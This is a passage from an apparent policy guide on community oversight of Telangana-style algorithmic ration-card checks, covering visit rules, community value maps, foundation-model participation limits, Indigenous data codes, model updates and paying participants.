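Telangana's experience suggests that a general duty to visit is not enough. The Pulitzer Center reports that the state still required physical checks after it introduced Samagra Vedika, yet no official went to Bismillah Bee's house. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that Supreme Court judges told the state it could not cancel cards before verifying. But the written order, *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (Supreme Court of India, 2022), only told the state to carry out field checks "expeditiously", without setting a number of days. About three months later, the state had processed 42 percent of the applications.

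India's national rules now set a deadline for visiting the household, but the visit comes after the grain has stopped. Under an amendment in force since 22 July 2025, states temporarily disable ration cards that nobody has used for six months (SCC Online, 2025). The state then has three months to visit the household and check its identity electronically, The Tribune reports. A family that spent six months working in another city could come home to a disabled card and wait three months for an officer, and the food office could still truthfully say that it visits before any final removal.

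The organisers can avoid such gaps by working through six questions with the groups and the office:

1. Who visits? A named food officer from outside the village comes alone, because the landless women feared the village head's influence.
2. By when? The officer comes within 14 days of the flag, at a time the family chooses, so that nobody loses a day's wages.
3. What happens to the ration meanwhile? The family receives it in full until the officer has signed a decision.
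4. What must the officer show? Officials in Telangana had to give reasons for overruling the software. Here the officer must give reasons for agreeing with it.
5. Who records the visit? The officer fills in a one-page form, reads it aloud and leaves a copy with the family. Each month a resident whom the groups trust checks the number of visits against the number of flags, without names.
6. What follows a breach? If nobody comes within 14 days, the flag lapses. If the grain stops without a visit, the office restores it within two days and pays for the food the family had to buy.

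The last answer matters most to whether the rule works, because it lets a flag lapse without the family having to complain. Compensation is also easy to calculate. Bee and her husband were entitled to up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram. The market price was about 40 rupees, so buying the full amount at that price would have cost them about 468 rupees more.

The organisers should explain the rule's drawback to the villagers. The 12 correctly flagged households would keep their grain for up to two more weeks, or longer if the office missed its deadline. The office may object that it has too few staff. If a district has 500 villages with 20 flags each, it needs 10,000 visits. Twenty officers who each make five visits a day could make 1,000 in ten working days, enough for 50 villages. The office could therefore meet the deadline by running the model on 50 villages every two weeks,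 and would finish the district in 20 weeks.

The groups should score this faster visit as a new option before the organisers send the rule to the office. The landowning men, who ranked visits third, might object to letting flags lapse. If the office accepts the rule, the district officer should issue it as a signed order, because a successor could more easily ignore a promise made at a meeting.

### Tracing a rule back to what people said

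Readers of the rule should be able to see which parts came from the villagers. Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) kept a record of this kind in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, for a proposed phone app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs. They surveyed 30 residents of Los Angeles County, seven of whom also joined a 90-minute online meeting. The residents looked at sketches of eight screens, including an invented risk score of 72 out of 100.

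The researchers then drew up an "AI Value Map", a table with nine rows. Each row lists something people valued, what participants said about it, one or more design requirements based on it, and what might go wrong if the designers ignore them. For example, 18 of the 28 people who answered a question about their concerns chose privacy or data security, and one worried about the app selling information to insurers. The map therefore requires the app to explain how it will use photographs before anyone uploads them, to let people delete them, and to share nothing with third parties without separate consent. About two-thirds of those asked said cost might stop them from following the app's advice, so the app should list free and cheap measures first.

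The study shows that researchers can record how a remark became a requirement, which lets other people challenge each step. It doesn't show that the requirements work or that anyone will follow them, because nobody had built the model. The researchers wrote the requirements themselves and plan to refine them with residents later. They also encouraged people from Altadena and Pacific Palisades, both badly damaged by the January 2025 fires, to take part, but nobody from either place did.

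The map also has no column for who must act. Its last column mostly lists the risk that residents will distrust the app or stop using it. That risk may worry a company that needs users, but not a food office, since families cannot opt out of the ration model. A ration version should replace this column with the name of the official who must act and the penalty for a breach. One row could begin with the women's remark that the village head would run the committee, followed by the clause that the officer comes alone and the penalty that a visit with the head present does not count. If a detail, such as the 14 days, did not come from the village, the table should include who suggested it.

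### What a village can change

The district office can grant some demands itself, but others need the state government or the supplier.

| Part of the system | A possible demand | Who could agree to it |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks | A visit before the grain stops | District office |
| Local settings | No more flags at one time than officers can visit | District office |
| Data | Correct a family's record, or stop using electricity bills | District office for one record, state government for a whole source |
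| Withdrawal | Ignore the model's flags | District office, unless state rules forbid it |
| Matching software | Require a closer match between names | State government and the supplier |

The last row would be harder still to change if the office used a chatbot built on a large company's language model, for example to answer questions about rations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the customer controls the instructions and documents it gives the model and the safeguards around it, but not the training data, the updates, what the company logs, or the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) adds that the customer's instructions remain subject to the company's basic rules. The villagers could ask for a chatbot that always names the appeals officer, but they could not decide how the company trains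 the next version.

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues called this limit the "participatory ceiling" in *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024). A foundation model is a large general model that other developers adapt to many uses. According to the paper, the ceiling exists because the companies that build these models have little incentive to share control, and because a model meant for every purpose gives people nothing specific to discuss. A teacher can say more about the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom than about whether a model should value respect above clarity.

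The paper therefore proposes two layers on top of the foundation. At the "surface", people who live with one particular use help decide whether to accept it and how they can refuse it or complain. Between the foundation and the surface is a "subfloor", where organisations in one field share data, tests and rules. In one of the paper's invented cases, patients' groups pool recordings of different accents to improve a tool that transcribes medical appointments, and each clinic then decides whether to use it. Groups such as ASEEM could pool records of wrong matches in the same way. One village with 8 bad flags has little influence over a software supplier, but combined records from 500 villages could show which kinds of names the software confuses.

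Later work mostly agrees about foundation models. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) write that no community process can realistically overcome the money and scale needed to train such models, and they concentrate on systems built on top of them. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026), which is about creative communities, puts more emphasis on governing the model itself. It observes that these communities usually govern where their data are stored and how they circulate, but not who may train a model on them or who controls the resulting model. Te Hiku Media, which controlled its own transcription tool, is an exception.

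The ration model is a much smaller system, and a contract may be the main obstacle to inspecting or changing it. When journalists asked for Samagra Vedika's source code, Telangana's information technology department refused because the supplier "had rights over" it. A state could insist on the right to inspect and adjust the software the next time it invites bids. The organisers should therefore send demands about the matching to the state government, with a date for a reply, even if the district officer says nothing can be done.

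*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends giving affected people more power than this, through paid community bodies with authority over the thresholds for deploying high-risk systems. In the ration village, such a body could set the number of wrong flags at which the office must stop using the model. Few offices would give up that decision voluntarily, but the organisers can still ask them to and record the answer.

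### Taking the results back

Researchers often leave without reporting what they found. In 1985 a researcher from the University of British Columbia collected 833 vials of blood from the Nuu-chah-nulth, an Indigenous people in western Canada, to look for a genetic cause of arthritis. He did not find one, and took the samples to Utah and later Oxford, where other scientists used them for unrelated work. Kabata (2024), in *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, quotes the complaint that "he never told us anything. He disappeared." Researchers also did not tell the Havasupai that the diabetes study they had agreed to found no genetic link. *Potential research ethics violations against an indigenous tribe in Ecuador* describes similar failures in research on the Waorani, including pressure to take part.

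An agreed timetable would make it harder to forget the ration village:

1. Before the organisers leave, each group copies its grid onto cloth or card and keeps the original. The organisers take a copy. Two people from different groups look after the originals, so that the village head does not end up with the only set.
2. Within two weeks, the facilitators return and read the results aloud to each group. People can correct them, or withdraw a remark they now think is dangerous.
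3. Within 30 days of receiving the corrected results, the office answers every request. A yes comes with a date, and a no comes with a reason. If somebody else must decide, the office names that person and forwards the request. "We will consider it" does not count as an answer.
4. An official delivers the answers in person, in the villagers' language, and takes questions. The villagers record him on a phone, since many of them could not consult a letter later.
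5. If the office misses the date, the organisers return anyway and say so. The groups decide whether to send the unanswered requests to the officer's superior, a journalist or a lawyer.

Anyone who wants to use the grids or recordings for a new purpose must ask the community again. When the Havasupai settled with Arizona's university authorities in 2010, they received $700,000 and got back their remaining blood samples. A village could not get its words back from a trained model, because deleting a recording does not remove what the model has already learned from it, so the request has to come before any training. Whoever asks should also tell the community who will own the new model, since people can agree to the training and still have no say over what happens next.

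### Codes for research and data, and whether people keep them

Indigenous organisations have already written rules for much of this. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) cover collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) sets out what the San, heavily studied Indigenous peoples of southern Africa, require of researchers.

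| Provision | What it would mean in the ration village |
|---|---|
| CARE: people have collective and individual rights to consent to the collection and use of their data. | A group's agreement does not allow the office to use one woman's recording if she objects. |
| CARE: communities must have access to data that help them govern themselves. | The office reads out how many flags were wrong. |
| CARE: records should state where data came from, their purpose and any limits on reuse. | Each recording opens with a spoken statement of what people agreed to. |
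| San Code: researchers must keep their promises, and the San complain of broken promises to give feedback. | The organisers book the return visit before the first meeting. |
| San Code: researchers must be honest about funding, purpose and any changes. | The facilitator says what the office is paying for, and returns if this changes. |
| San Code: researchers should discuss possible benefits with the San and make sure they reach the community. | The groups discuss what the village will gain before they start scoring. |

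These codes may not formally cover the village. CARE concerns Indigenous peoples, although the UK Data Service considers its emphasis on benefit, responsibility and control relevant to other research. If the village were Indigenous, CARE would be the minimum standard. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) adds that a community's own rules take priority where they exist, and that CARE also applies to data collected in the past. For the food office, that past data would include the records the model already uses.

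There is little evidence on whether researchers follow such codes, and most of it covers what they report rather than what they do. *Indigenous data governance approaches applied in research using routinely collected health data* (Engstrom, Lobo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 85 studies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Of these, 93 percent reported ethics approval, but only 33 percent explained how the researchers had handled consent, and 21 percent described any Indigenous guiding principles. About 41 percent discussed control of the data, but 18 studies described rules that left control with state health services, and only 15 described control by Indigenous peoples.

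Two other studies looked at CONSIDER, a checklist for reporting research that involves Indigenous peoples. *Assessment of Racial Misclassification Among American Indian and Alaska Native Identity* found that 66 articles met an average of three of the checklist's eight parts, and only 27 of them met the part on sharing results. In *Use of the CONSIDER statement by eye health researchers*, just over a third of the 39 researchers surveyed had already heard of the checklist.

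Codes may work better when somebody can withhold something from those who ignore them. Engstrom and colleagues found that the share of studies with statements about control of data rose from 10 percent in 2013–2015 to 63 percent in 2020–2022, and they link this to journals requiring a statement on data availability. Researchers can meet that requirement with an empty statement, but they do have to write one. The San can refuse to work with an institution whose researchers break their code, and have considered publishing offenders' names in a "black book". A contract is easier to enforce than a code, and according to the Global Code of Conduct's *Africa*, the code's values also appear in an agreement by which the rooibos tea industry shares benefits with holders of traditional knowledge.

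It can also be unclear who speaks for a community. Kabata points out that the San live in several countries, while the South African San Council works in only one. Kabata also cites research in which San people made their own decisions without consulting the council. The ration village would have the same problem on a smaller scale if its head gave permission to reuse the landless women's recordings. The group that made a record should decide what happens to it.

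### When the model changes

The model that people accepted in March may have changed by October. Suppose an update raises the number of flags in the village from 20 to 26. Sixteen are correct, 10 are wrong, and the model misses only 2 households that are not entitled. It now classes 188 of the 200 households correctly, or 94 percent instead of 93. The supplier could advertise this as an improvement, but two more entitled families would be at risk of losing their grain, and the villagers, who reluctantly accepted 8 wrong flags, have not agreed to 10.

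The model can also get worse even if nobody changes it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that systems may lose accuracy after deployment because the world no longer matches the data they learned from. Villagers marry, move, die and sell motorbikes, and the records may go out of date. Elmqvist and colleagues likewise argue that designers cannot settle an AI system's design at the start and must keep renegotiating it with the people it affects.

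The signed order should therefore list the events after which the office must call a new session:

- The supplier changes the matching software, or the state changes supplier.
- The office adds a source of data, such as phone or bank records.
- The government changes who is entitled to grain.
- Another agency, such as the police, gets access to the merged records.
- Officers' visits show that more flags are wrong than the groups accepted.
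- The office stops making visits, or asks to shorten them.

The villagers cannot detect most of these events, so the contract should require the supplier to tell the office about updates, and the office should tell the village. The organisers can also keep a set of invented households, like those they used to check people's understanding, and run them through the software every few months. If the answers change, something in the system has changed. A small set will miss many changes, so fifty households would be better than four.

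The visit rule makes it easier to track wrong flags, because an officer who visits every flagged family learns which ones are entitled. The officer may still be reluctant to write down the office's mistakes, so the trusted resident should ask a few families whether the form matches what happened. Because officers visit only flagged families, they learn nothing from these visits about households that the model missed.

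Even if nothing on the list happens, the groups should score the options again after about six months, because by then they will know how the rule works. Facilitators should use the same wording, hide the old scores until people have finished, and invite families that have lost their grain since the first session. In small groups the repeat costs only seven and a half days' wages, so cost is a weak reason to skip it. A drop from five seeds to two might mean that officers come late or that different women attended, so the facilitator should ask which before reporting a change of opinion.

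### Paying people without buying their agreement

Repeated sessions are fair only if somebody covers the participants' costs. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes that communities share decisions throughout a system's life, including maintenance, and have the right to veto it. In the paper's workshops, one participant said that monthly meetings were possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. The 20 participants were researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, so the comment was an informed guess about other people's needs. A mother in the ration village would probably also ask for her lost wages.

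Paying people nothing is no safer ethically than paying them. The usual objection to payment is that it can become an inducement that persuades people to accept something they would otherwise refuse. The San Code criticizes researchers for offering bribes, but also for exaggerating their lack of resources to avoid providing any benefits.

A normal day's wage seems a reasonable compromise. It leaves a labourer no worse off for attending, and is unlikely to persuade someone to come who has a serious reason to stay away. But a hungry family may come for a day's wage even if they are afraid of the food office. Paying less would not remove this pressure, because the poorest would still need the money. The organisers should instead make the meeting safer, and hold it only if they would be willing to let a frightened person attend. They can also pay at the start, so that nobody has to stay to collect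 the money.

An independent organisation should make the payment, because people may feel that they owe the food officer a good score if he hands out banknotes. A bank transfer could appear in the records that a model checks, and Telangana limited rural food security cards to families with incomes of up to 150,000 rupees a year. The organisers should therefore get written confirmation that the office will not count the payment as income.

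Long-term payment creates a different risk. People who earn a regular fee from a review committee may hesitate to recommend that the office scrap the model, because that would also end the committee. Short terms would help, and so would a fund that keeps paying members for a few months after the system stops.

### When the record protects the office

A deployer can use a report on villagers' views against villagers who later complain. Telangana official Jayesh Ranjan claimed public approval without such a report, telling journalists that Samagra Vedika was "appreciated by the Citizens". A report on a village consultation would have made his claim sound much better supported.

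Official phrases about procedure can have a similar effect. Answering a question in India's parliament, the Department of Food and Public Distribution said Punjab had removed flagged people from its ration lists after "field verification and due process". That may be accurate, but a family that doesn't remember a visit needs a dated form to dispute the claim.

The organisers can make the report harder to misuse by putting four statements on its first page and reading them aloud at the meeting where the office gives its answers:

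- Taking part was not consent to the model.
- Nobody gave up the right to appeal, complain or go to court.
- The results apply only to the version of the system that people discussed, and expire on a stated date.
- Anyone who cites the village's support must also cite the demands that the office refused.

A food office should get credit for the consultation it carried out, because without credit it might see little reason to consult anybody. If it met 30 residents, received seven requests and accepted three, it can say so. It should not say that the village approved the model, or tell a wrongly flagged family that its neighbours agreed to the procedure. The widow's complaint is that she has no tractor, and her neighbours' scores have no bearing on whether she owns one.

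The record can also help people who complain. Before the exercise, a family whose grain stopped without a visit could only argue that the office had treated it unfairly, but afterwards it could take the signed order to the appeal and play the recording of the officer promising to visit within 14 days.
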